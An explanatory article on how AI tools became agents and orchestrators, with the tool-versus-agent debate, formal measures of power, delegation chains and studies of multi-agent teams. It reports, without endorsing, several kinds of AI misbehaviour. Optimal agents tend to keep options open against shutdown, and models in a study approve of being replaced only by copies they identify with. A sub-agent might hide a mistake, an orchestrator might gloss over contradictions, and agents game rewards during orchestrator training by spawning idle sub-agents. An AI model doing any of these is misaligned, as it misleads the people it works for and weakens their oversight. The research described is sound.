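# From AI tools to AI systems that direct other agents: how the transition happens and who gains power

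## What are AI tools, agents and orchestrators?

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that returns an answer or a plan and leaves a person to act on it. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents and judges the results. For the first few years after chatbots became popular, people mostly used AI models as tools. By late 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and in many of those teams another AI assigns the work.

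Suppose the owner of a small bicycle company wants a report on the market for electric cargo bikes. With a tool AI, the owner asks who the main competitors are, then asks about prices, and perhaps requests an outline for the report. The owner still has to read the competitors' financial accounts, call the dealers and decide which figures to believe, and a wrong answer from the AI does no harm until somebody acts on it.

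An agent takes on the whole job. It searches the web, downloads company accounts, fills in a spreadsheet, finds that one price list is out of date, looks for a newer one and sends the finished report. Companies already sell agents like this. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service in which a subscriber gives an agent a role, such as researching a market, and the agent plans the tasks, carries them out and returns the result for review. The owner of the bicycle company now reviews a report and may never see most of the steps that led to it.

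An orchestrator would divide the report among sub-agents, which are agents that work on tasks the orchestrator assigns. One would research the competitors, another the prices, and another the safety rules in each country. The orchestrator writes their instructions, reads what they return, sends back any weak chapter for revision and combines the rest. It makes these decisions without a person, whereas in a human office a head of research would make them.

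Some groups of agents have a less clear leader. In *Agent team*, Rijo (2026) uses the term for several agents that pursue the same goal. They divide up the work, pick their own tasks from a common list and can write to one another without an intermediary, though most such teams still have a leader. In Rijo's example, a team of 16 agents running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

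A principal is a person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Anthropic uses the word for itself, for the businesses that build products on Claude and for the people who use those products, so an agent can have several principals at once. In the cargo-bike example, the owner is the orchestrator's principal, and the orchestrator is the principal of its sub-agents.

An orchestrator delegates when it gives a sub-agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves more than dividing up a job, because the delegator also assigns responsibility and authority, and somebody must then be accountable for the outcome. In this sense, an orchestrator delegates when it lets a sub-agent spend €200 on whichever market data looks best, but a program that calls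 a subroutine to add up a column does not.

A delegation chain forms when the recipient of a task can delegate it further. The owner delegates to the orchestrator, which delegates to the sub-agent on prices, which may delegate to another that reads only German dealers' websites. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models this on the transfer of duties in contract law and lets each agent pass on a portion of its authority. The person at the top can attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a maximum length for the chain. Real arrangements branch, so *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws them as a graph that connects users, agents, sub-agents and software tools. Goals, context, authority and accountability pass along the links.

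"Tool", "agent" and "orchestrator" describe the job a system is doing, whatever its software. The same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent when it has a browser and a company credit card. An argument that began in 2012 was mainly about how easily a tool turns into an agent.

### The tool-versus-agent debate

The Singularity Institute was a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a system to pursue a goal with overwhelming force, and concluded that everything depended on giving it the right one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption that the system would pursue a goal at all.

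In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool rather than an agent. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely side effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Nearly all software keeps these two steps separate, so a programmer can leave out the execution. Karnofsky concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and that it would be far safer than an agent while remaining extraordinarily useful.

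Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Much of the reply concerns a step that seems harmless, in which the tool summarises its plan. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree with billions of positions. If a very advanced planner explained why a certain DNA sequence would cure cancer, people might have no way to check the explanation. The system could be designed to favour plans and explanations that users understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user, which is already a way of acting on the world. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

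Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. An advanced plan would probably read like "type this sequence of commands", so a person choosing between plans would be choosing between summaries of them. Armstrong rated the tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". These objections have little force against a route planner, whose user can check the route against the road. They get stronger as the gap widens between what the system can work out and what its user can check, and a forty-page market report is already harder to check than a route.

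Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally waits for permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the programs that consult them and forget the others. Yudkowsky observed that engineers usually leave out human advice when the burden of getting it outweighs its benefit.

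In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four types of AI system. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, defines them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to behave in a goal-directed way. The agent that writes one cargo-bike report and stops is a modest genie. It would be a modest sovereign if it watched the market indefinitely and adjusted the company's prices as it saw fit. Bostrom thought that the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and that each of the four types could more or less imitate the others. The types therefore differ more in how people might keep control of them than in what they can ultimately do.

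Bostrom warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be "a source of immense power" for whoever operates it. His four types classify AI systems by their relation to the people above them, regardless of whether the systems direct other agents.

### Why agents won

The essayist Gwern made the most direct case against Karnofsky's forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of the argument is economic. A process is limited by its slowest step, which is increasingly the person as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's share of the market report takes nine hours and the owner's checking takes one. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job falls from ten hours to just under two, more than half of which is checking. However fast the AI gets, the job will still take at least an hour, while a competitor who skips the checking can keep getting faster.

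The person may make the result worse as well as slow the work down. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

The other half of the case is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to think about a hard case and which experiment to run next, and these choices make it better at answering questions too. The Go program AlphaGo became about as strong as a professional by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then surpassed every human by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, given enough experience to learn when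 acting is useless, because it can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof covers only performance, not whether the agent is as safe or as easy to supervise, and Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

The evidence was mixed for a while. Large language models gained most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is about as tool-like as training can be. Yet they were far more general than either side had expected of systems with so little agency. Gwern later noted with some surprise how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after training only on text prediction. In April 2023, a participant in the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because companies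 were turning their models into agents as fast as they could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs don't remain just tools because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and because customers want agents. By August 2026, *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) described the chat window that waits for a question as the recent past. Mollick writes that for some time after models could do hours of work, a person generally still had to decide what work to give them, but "that is no longer always true".

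The forum writer Mo Putera quotes an account of a team of Claude agents that wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, closely following Andrew Wiles's original, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The work took a little under two weeks and about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. A person reading at an ordinary pace, day and night, would need about thirty years to get through that much. Lean could check the finished proof, so nobody had to, but no equivalent program exists for checking a market report.

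Gwern was right that agents would prevail over tools. The economic half of the argument has held up better than the half about learning, since much of the models' general ability came from static text and their agency largely came later. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to outrun their rivals, but treated this as the recklessness of a programmer who ignores conventional wisdom about safety, whereas it turned out to be ordinary product development. Karnofsky had also suspected that the tool-agent distinction explained why experts seemed so unworried about advanced AI, but announced a change of mind about its risks in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). A decade later, Karnofsky is listed as a contributor to Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its agents to behave.

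Developers can still follow one part of Karnofsky's 2012 proposal by having a person review the plan before the agent carries it out, as his driver looked at the route before setting off. A service that returns its finished work for review provides some of this oversight, but only after the agent has run searches, spent money and sent messages.

### Is AI still a tool?

Some scholars reject the word "agent" for AI. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who said on television that AI is an agent and could take power away from people. Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. The paper argues that current machines do none of this, so AI remains an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control.

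Much of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Engineers who call a system an agent mean that it selects and carries out actions, which it can do without intending anything in Margaryan's sense. But Margaryan has the stronger argument about responsibility. If a sub-agent invents a sales figure and the bicycle company orders a thousand frames because of it, blaming the sub-agent is useless, since it can't pay compensation or lose its reputation. The people who deployed it, or the company that built it, have to answer for the mistake. Margaryan also draws on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs to argue that when agency seems to pass from individuals to machines, it actually passes to those who design and control the machines.

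The tool view is weaker at describing who makes the choices. A carpenter decides every blow of a hammer. The owner of the bicycle company set the goal and will answer for the result, but did not pick the sub-agents, write their instructions or decide which chapter was good enough. Margaryan demands that such systems be "under human control", but calling them tools does not ensure that they are.

A better tool lets its user do more, while an orchestrator also decides what others do. How abruptly this change happens matters too, because going from one agent to three may be more of the same, but handing over a whole research department may not be. The change could give power to the owner, who no longer depends on analysts who might object or resign, or to the company that supplies the orchestrator and can alter it overnight. If nobody checks the assignments any more, the orchestrator itself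 could conceivably gain power.

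## How does gaining capability differ from commanding others?

Power-to is the ability to bring about results, while power-over is the ability to get another agent, human or artificial, to do what it would not otherwise have done. The owner of the bicycle company gains power-to by learning to weld. Hiring a welder gives the owner some power-over, since the welder makes frames on request, but it also adds power-to, because the company can now build frames. Commanding others is therefore one way of becoming more capable, and you can't tell from the finished frames alone whether the owner learned to weld or hired a welder.

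Power-over need not harm the person subject to it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. If AI systems left people unable to get food or build a meaningful life, they would lose power-to, which Bales treats as a separate harm.

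### Measuring power-to

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned power-to into a number. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a reward. To measure an agent's power in a state, they take many possible goals, work out how well the agent could do on each one if it always chose the best action, and average the results:

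POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here, s is the present state, R(s) is its reward, and V\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. E is the average over all the goals. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its present state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

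Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The second state adds less if the agent can't stay there. If the agent can visit it only on every other step, its power is about 7/12, provided it values the future almost as much as the present.

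The result depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded staying in the dead end, the dead end would be the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues address this by proving that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The proof covers agents that always act optimally, which real AI systems don't.

The measure also doesn't distinguish an agent's own skill from the obedience of others, because it counts sub-agents as part of the agent's environment. An orchestrator with twenty willing sub-agents can reach more outcomes than it could alone, so its measured power rises just as if it had learned to do the work itself.

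### Measuring power-over

A measure of power-over needs a second party. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed one that compares two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x when A asks, and p₂ the probability that B does x when A does not ask. A's power over B, for that act, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a sub-agent checks German dealers' prices with probability 0.9 when the orchestrator tells it to, and with probability 0.2 when it doesn't. On Dahl's measure, the orchestrator's power is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the sub-agent would have checked them with probability 0.9 anyway, the orchestrator's power is zero, however obedient the sub-agent looks. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. Nobody would call it power when they all do so, but a policeman who diverts the traffic from its usual route does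 have some. In another of Dahl's examples, a professor's threat to fail a student called Jones raises the chance that Jones will read a certain book over the holidays from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, so the professor's power is 0.98. The measure can even be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead.

Each value of M applies to one kind of act and one set of people, and Dahl saw no general way to add them up. A professor can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the police can stop half the drivers on a street from overstaying the parking limit, but it makes little sense to ask which of them has more power. Similarly, if an orchestrator has a power of 0.7 over each of twenty sub-agents, those values can't be added to give it a total power of 14.

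In practice, p₂ is harder to find because it requires knowing what would have happened without the request. Dahl and two colleagues had to rely on recorded votes when they ranked US senators by influence. A senator who merely guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would have ranked first, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. The problem is easier to solve with AI systems because a developer can run the same sub-agent a hundred times with the instruction and a hundred times without it.

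### Dominance, bargaining and getting what one wants

M does not show why B complies. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes three kinds of power in *Three Notions of "Power"* and illustrates each with a person.

Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, or authority over others. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often gave them more valuable gifts in return, so his authority did not win him good bargains. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade. Facebook paid $1 billion for the company in 2012, when it had only 13 employees, so he had few people to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, had the power to get what he wanted. During a smallpox epidemic in 1774, he deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that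 protected them from smallpox. Louis XV of France had both authority and wealth, but he died of smallpox that same year.

Dominance and bargaining power both produce a positive M, because orders and payments can both get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Jesty's power was power-to, and it depended on knowledge he could hardly have bought, because most people couldn't tell real immunisation from the many fakes. Wentworth argues that this kind of power has no single scale, because the ability to prevent smallpox can't be converted into the ability to reverse ageing. Turner and colleagues get a single scale only by averaging over goals, and the average hides which goals the agent is good at achieving.

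Wentworth expects dominance to matter less among highly capable agents and regards it as a simple trick that evolved to spare animals harmful fights. A commenter on the essay objected that dominance is the ability to make credible threats, which supports law, taxation and defence, and so will remain crucial. Neither account fits the relation between an orchestrator and its sub-agents very well. A sub-agent follows instructions because its developer trained it to, not out of fear of the orchestrator or for pay. Dahl called the resources that power draws on its "base". The base of the professor's power over Jones was the right to fail him. The base of an orchestrator's power is largely the training of its sub-agents, which the developer can change.

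### What delegation adds to dividing up a job

Delegating a job involves more than dividing it into tasks, because it also passes on authority and responsibility and leaves somebody accountable. Tomašev and colleagues add that delegation requires clear roles and limits, a clear statement of the delegator's intent, and some basis for trust.

When the orchestrator delegates the price chapter of the cargo-bike report, the sub-agent gets the authority to choose the dealers and the responsibility for producing the chapter. But a person or a company is still accountable if the prices are wrong, so authority can be delegated much further down the chain than accountability.

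In Tomašev and colleagues' account, the agents with the most freedom pursue any number of their own sub-goals without asking permission. Most delegation allows less freedom, and how much is safe depends partly on whether the delegator can check the result and undo a mistake. For example, a sub-agent that drafts an email to a dealer needs less supervision than one that sends it.

The paper also borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations. The zone is the range of instructions that workers carry out without weighing each one, once they accept someone's authority. Current AI systems have a wide zone because they generally comply unless a request breaks a safety rule. If an owner vaguely asks for "the cheapest competitor" and the orchestrator takes this to include second-hand bikes, each agent further down may pass the mistake on. Tomašev and colleagues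 want agents that can recognise an ambiguous request and question it, even when it breaks no rule. Such questioning would sometimes lower M but leave the delegator better off.

### A test for command

Dahl's measure alone would make a calculator the perfect subordinate, since it adds up a column whenever somebody asks and never otherwise. Dahl avoided this by considering only relations among people. To cover AI systems, this reference combines Dahl's measure with Tomašev and colleagues' account of delegation in a test of its own. One agent commands another party when all of these hold:

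- **Discretion:** the other party has some choice about how to do the task, or whether to do it.
- **Difference:** the instruction changes what the other party does, so that M is above zero.
- **Reason:** the other party treats the instruction itself as a reason to act.

The condition about reasons separates commands from information. If a sub-agent reports that German prices have risen by 8%, the orchestrator may change its plans, but because of the prices and not because the sub-agent told it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, makes the same distinction by defining Claude's principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. A Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its Claude sub-agents, so they should generally follow its instructions. What they send back counts as information, even if it contains instructions. A developer can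 test this condition by sending an agent the same instruction from a principal and then in a stranger's email. If the agent acts on it only when it comes from the principal, the agent is responding to who gave the instruction, which it can do without being conscious.

The table applies the test to five parties an orchestrator might turn to for the cargo-bike report. An agent's context is the text it can consider at one time, such as its instructions, the documents it has opened and its work so far.

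| Other party | Discretion | Difference | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | Yes | No | Use of a tool |
| Copy of the same model | Yes | Depends on what the copy already has in its context | Yes, if the copy counts as another party | Unclear |
| Sub-agent with its own context | Yes | Yes | Yes | Command |
| Another company's agent | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not | Bargaining or persuasion |
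| Hired person | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the job | Command, within limits |

A dealer's agent may quote a price when the orchestrator asks for one, but it works for the dealer. Askell and colleagues write that Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents that aren't its principals, even if those agents are also Claude. The orchestrator must therefore offer something in return or make a good case. It would command the dealer's agent if the dealer told that agent to take the orchestrator's orders.

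If the orchestrator hires a photographer to take pictures of the bikes, the photographer agrees to follow its instructions about the pictures, but can ignore an instruction to repaint the shop and can quit.

### Why copies are the hard case

Many sub-agents run on the same model as their orchestrator. Anthropic describes the sub-agents in Claude Code, its programming product, as other "Claudes" that work in parallel on different parts of a task. Power-over requires two parties, so a person who raises an arm doesn't command it. Whether an orchestrator commands its copies therefore depends on whether they are separate agents or more like parts of the orchestrator.

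In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies work with systems from several other companies, and the household ends up illegally using a defence contractor's network. Before a court can hold any of the AIs responsible, it has to know how many there are. Arbel and colleagues would count them by their goals, and they explain why using twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna is punished whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, punishing one of them achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as one.

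By this standard, copies that all care about the finished market report, regardless of which copy writes it, are parts of one agent. A copy that cares only about finishing its own chapter is a separate agent, and might hide a mistake from the orchestrator to get the chapter accepted. Arbel and colleagues admit that goals are hard to observe, since two copies with different goals can behave alike.

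What each copy knows also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether a language model's mind belongs to a single running copy or to the model, whose character traits reappear in every copy. The main objection to the second view is that the copies have no psychological connection, so two of them can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. For example, two copies may disagree about a price because one has read last year's price list and the other has read this year's.

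Under Dahl's measure, one copy's power over another depends on what the other already has in its context. Suppose two copies of the same model have read the same documents and the same request from the owner, and each would check the German dealers with probability 0.9. If one tells the other to check them, the instruction changes nothing and M is zero, though an observer would see perfect obedience, as with the chameleon in the Senate. Now suppose the second copy starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's message. Without the message it would do nothing, so p₂ is zero and M is 0.9.

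In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026), Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho told five models that an identical deployment, with the same context and goals, was running elsewhere, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. The researchers then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to, without expressing any wishes or intentions. Versions that learned to identify with their weights, the numbers that training produces, called the identical deployment "me" in 70% of answers. Versions that identified with their preferences did so in 83% of answers, and those that identified with a single running process never did.

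The training also affected which replacements the models would accept. The versions that identified with their weights approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical deployment 74% of the time, but by an unrelated one only 18%. These were answers to written scenarios, and none of the models was actually directing its copies. Still, the answers suggest that developers can influence, even by accident, whether a model treats its copies as itself.

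Shared weights do very little to determine whether an orchestrator is commanding another agent. A copy with its own context and task is best treated as a sub-agent, because it can misread an instruction or find a reason to object to it. If a copy has the same context and goals as the orchestrator and would have done the same thing anyway, it is closer to an added capability.

### What remains when the workers stop obeying

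Suppose an AI produces 10 units of work a day. It could improve itself and produce 15, or it could spend its time directing 20 workers who produce 3 units each, for a total of 60. Both choices increase its power-to, but directing the workers increases it far more.

Then the workers stop obeying. The AI that improved itself still produces 15 units, because it never depended on them. The AI that directed them has to return to its own work and produces 10 units, a loss of five-sixths. In Turner and colleagues' terms, commanding the workers was a state that the AI could reach but not be sure of staying in.

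Directing the workers can still be the better choice. If they all obey on one day in ten and all refuse on the other nine, directing them yields 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 units a day on average, the same as the improvement. An AI that cares only about its average output should therefore prefer the workers if they obey more than one day in ten. But an owner who needs at least 12 units every day should prefer the improvement.

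It also matters whether the workers refuse separately or together. If twenty people each obey on nine days out of ten, independently, they produce an average of 54 units a day, and half or more of them refuse on only about seven days in a million. Twenty copies of one model may share a flaw that makes them all refuse at once. If that happened on one day in ten, average output would be about the same, at 55 units, but output on that day would fall to 10. Real copies have different contexts, so their refusals would probably be less closely linked. People can also choose to refuse together by going on strike.

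The 20 workers can take away 50 of the 60 units, which gives them some influence over the AI that directs them. Only whoever runs the computers has that kind of influence over an AI that improved itself, and they can switch off either AI.

### Would a capable enough AI need subordinates?

In a comment on *Three Notions of "Power"*, Wentworth argues that hierarchies work badly at scale because everything has to wait for the attention of the person at the top, while those lower down lack the information and incentives to coordinate on their own. An AI capable enough to keep track of everything in the company might avoid this problem. But Wentworth objects that such an AI wouldn't need subordinates, since it isn't limited by its number of hands and could do all the work itself.

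Present systems are a long way from a single agent that can do a large team's work. The team of Claude agents that wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about 5,000 tokens per second. To match it, a single agent would have had to sustain that speed and keep the important parts of the work in its context. Splitting the work lets many agents run at once, each with only the material it needs. Experiments on agent teams have found that how much this helps depends on the task.

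A larger context would not remove every reason to use a second agent. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that programmers have a fresh instance of Claude review a change to a program, given only the change. The fresh instance is no smarter than the one that wrote the change, but its context contains none of the earlier decisions, which the original instance could easily keep agreeing with. An AI that kept everything in its context would lose this independence.

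Tomašev and colleagues treat the choice between doing a task and delegating it as a question of cost. An agent can do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one, and each option has its own cost and chance of failure. Greater capability lets an agent do more alone, but it can also widen the agent's span of control, the number of subordinates it can direct and check reliably.

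Wentworth expects that capable agents who do need one another will mostly coordinate through markets and other arrangements without a hierarchy. By Wentworth's account, markets need work that divides into standard parts whose quality a buyer can verify. A computer-checked proof divides this way fairly well, but a market report doesn't, because the owner can't easily tell a careful chapter from a plausible one. An orchestrator that gives instructions and asks for revisions is most useful for this second kind of work. Some subordinates also have things that an AI can't acquire by thinking harder. The photographer can walk into a shop in Hamburg and sign a contract there, and even an AI that kept track of everything would have to ask the photographer to do so.

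## How does one AI direct many others, and when does it help?

An orchestrator works in a loop. It looks at the state of the job, acts, looks again, and stops when it judges the goal met. One of its possible actions is to create a sub-agent. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a set of 400 test tasks for orchestrators, describe each new sub-agent by four choices:

φ = (r, m, τ, c)

Here, r is the sub-agent's role, m is the model it runs on, τ is the set of tools it may use, and c is its starting context, including its instructions. In earlier systems, programmers fixed the roles and the flow of messages in advance. In this newer kind of system, the orchestrator chooses all four while the job is running.

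### One run, step by step

If the owner now wants the cargo-bike report to cover all of Europe, the orchestrator first has to interpret the request. The owner hasn't said whether three-wheelers count or how old a price may be. The orchestrator can ask or decide for itself, but if it decides without asking, the owner may never learn that there was a choice.

Next, it splits the job, perhaps into competitors, prices and safety rules. A bad split is hard to spot afterwards. If no sub-agent is assigned the leasing market, the report will have no chapter on leasing, and an owner who doesn't know that companies lease cargo bikes won't notice the omission.

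The orchestrator then writes the instructions. Each sub-agent starts with a separate context, so a few paragraphs of instructions may be all it knows about what the owner wants. A single agent can look back over its whole history, but a team has to compress that history into messages, which loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a "coordination tax". If the owner's old emails show that the company sells mainly to couriers, and the orchestrator leaves this out, the sub-agent researching competitors may spend its time on family bikes.

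The orchestrator also picks each sub-agent's model and tools. It might give the price lists to a cheap model and the safety rules to an expensive one. Some tools give a sub-agent authority, such as a company credit card that lets it buy market data or a company email account that lets it write to dealers. The sub-agents then run at the same time.

The orchestrator checks results as they come in. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a case in which a specialist sub-agent made the same mistake as an agent working alone. Tests of that part of the work exposed the mistake, the specialist fixed it, and the supervising agent independently confirmed the fix. Few such tests exist for a market report. The orchestrator can check a price against a dealer's website, but it has to judge whether the chapter on competitors is any good.

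If a sub-agent fails or gets stuck, the orchestrator can rewrite the instructions, give the task to another sub-agent, or drop it. Then it merges the results it has, which is the step models do worst. Gao and colleagues had a language model score orchestrators on splitting, delegating and merging, and merging consistently scored lowest. In the cargo-bike report, one sub-agent might list fourteen competitors while another gives prices for eleven. The orchestrator should find out whether three companies don't publish their prices or whether the sub-agents understood "competitor" differently, but it could instead write "about a dozen" without checking.

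Finally, the directing AI has to decide when to stop. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which one to use, how to communicate, how to merge the results and when to stop. Zhang collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found no reinforcement-learning method among them that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

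The owner sees the request and the finished report. A product may also show its plan, or ask for permission before it buys something. Otherwise, no person reviews how the orchestrator interpreted the request, divided the job, worded the instructions, chose the models, rejected drafts or resolved contradictions. A log may record these decisions, but it can be long. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, says its K2.6 model can coordinate 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. At one minute per step, a person would need about 67 hours to read that log.

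### Training a model to orchestrate

A developer can turn an ordinary model into an orchestrator by giving it a way to create sub-agents and telling it how to use them. Moonshot went further and trained a model to direct sub-agents, which Zhang calls the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents at once, but Zhang found no public statement from either company on whether it trains that coordination with reinforcement learning.

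In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. When a team of agents does the task, it is hard to tell which agent's behaviour led to the score. A report can be right even though one sub-agent did poor work, or wrong even though nineteen out of twenty did well. Moonshot avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treats whatever they return as part of the orchestrator's environment. Kimi's public explainer, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the sub-agents to players.

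The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result, and the other two prevent failures during training. An orchestrator can learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse", so r_parallel rewards it for creating sub-agents. It could then earn that reward by creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for the sub-tasks they complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the final result.

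Moonshot also limits how long the job may take. It measures this in critical steps, which count only the slowest sub-agent in each group that runs at the same time:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

For each stage t of the job, S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to merge their results. That makes 54 steps in total but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps, because only the slowest sub-agent counts. Adding a fourth sub-agent doesn't help if the slowest still needs 30. Splitting the 30-step task into three 10-step tasks that run in parallel reduces the critical steps to 1 + 12 + 1 = 14. The orchestrator therefore learns to look for the task that delays the whole job.

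Moonshot never told the model to work in parallel, but the training tasks included broad searches and large batches of downloads, which one agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The trained swarm's main advantage on broad searches was speed. It was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, while its F1 score, which combines how many of the right items it found with how many of its finds were right, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

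Counting critical steps leaves out the computation that extra sub-agents use, so fifty sub-agents add no more to the count than one does if none of them takes longer. *E³-Orch* (2026), a newer method that also trains only the orchestrator, bases the reward on the cost of the run as well as the result and the completeness of the plans. Neither method rewards the orchestrator for dividing the work in a way that a person could follow.

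### Does a team beat a single agent?

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and a matched reasoning budget, so that a team couldn't do better just by using more computation. The table compares the average success rates of a single agent and a team under an orchestrator.

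| Type of task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

They also tried teams without an orchestrator and teams whose sub-agents could talk to one another as well as to the orchestrator. The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, but that average includes both a large gain and a large loss.

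The records of the runs show the reason for the difference. One Minecraft task was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe, another check which materials were available and a third do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the messages between them used up reasoning that the task needed. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read the news while another read a company's official filings and a third studied its operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

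*AutoSwarm* used the same Minecraft benchmark and includes cases where a team did better than a single agent. In one, a single agent burned its only log to make charcoal and then declared the task impossible. In the team, a sub-agent that specialised in recipes pointed out that the log had to become planks first. These cases show that a second agent can help in a sequential task if it knows something the first has overlooked. The researchers selected them to show how their system works, so we can't use them to estimate how often a specialist helps.

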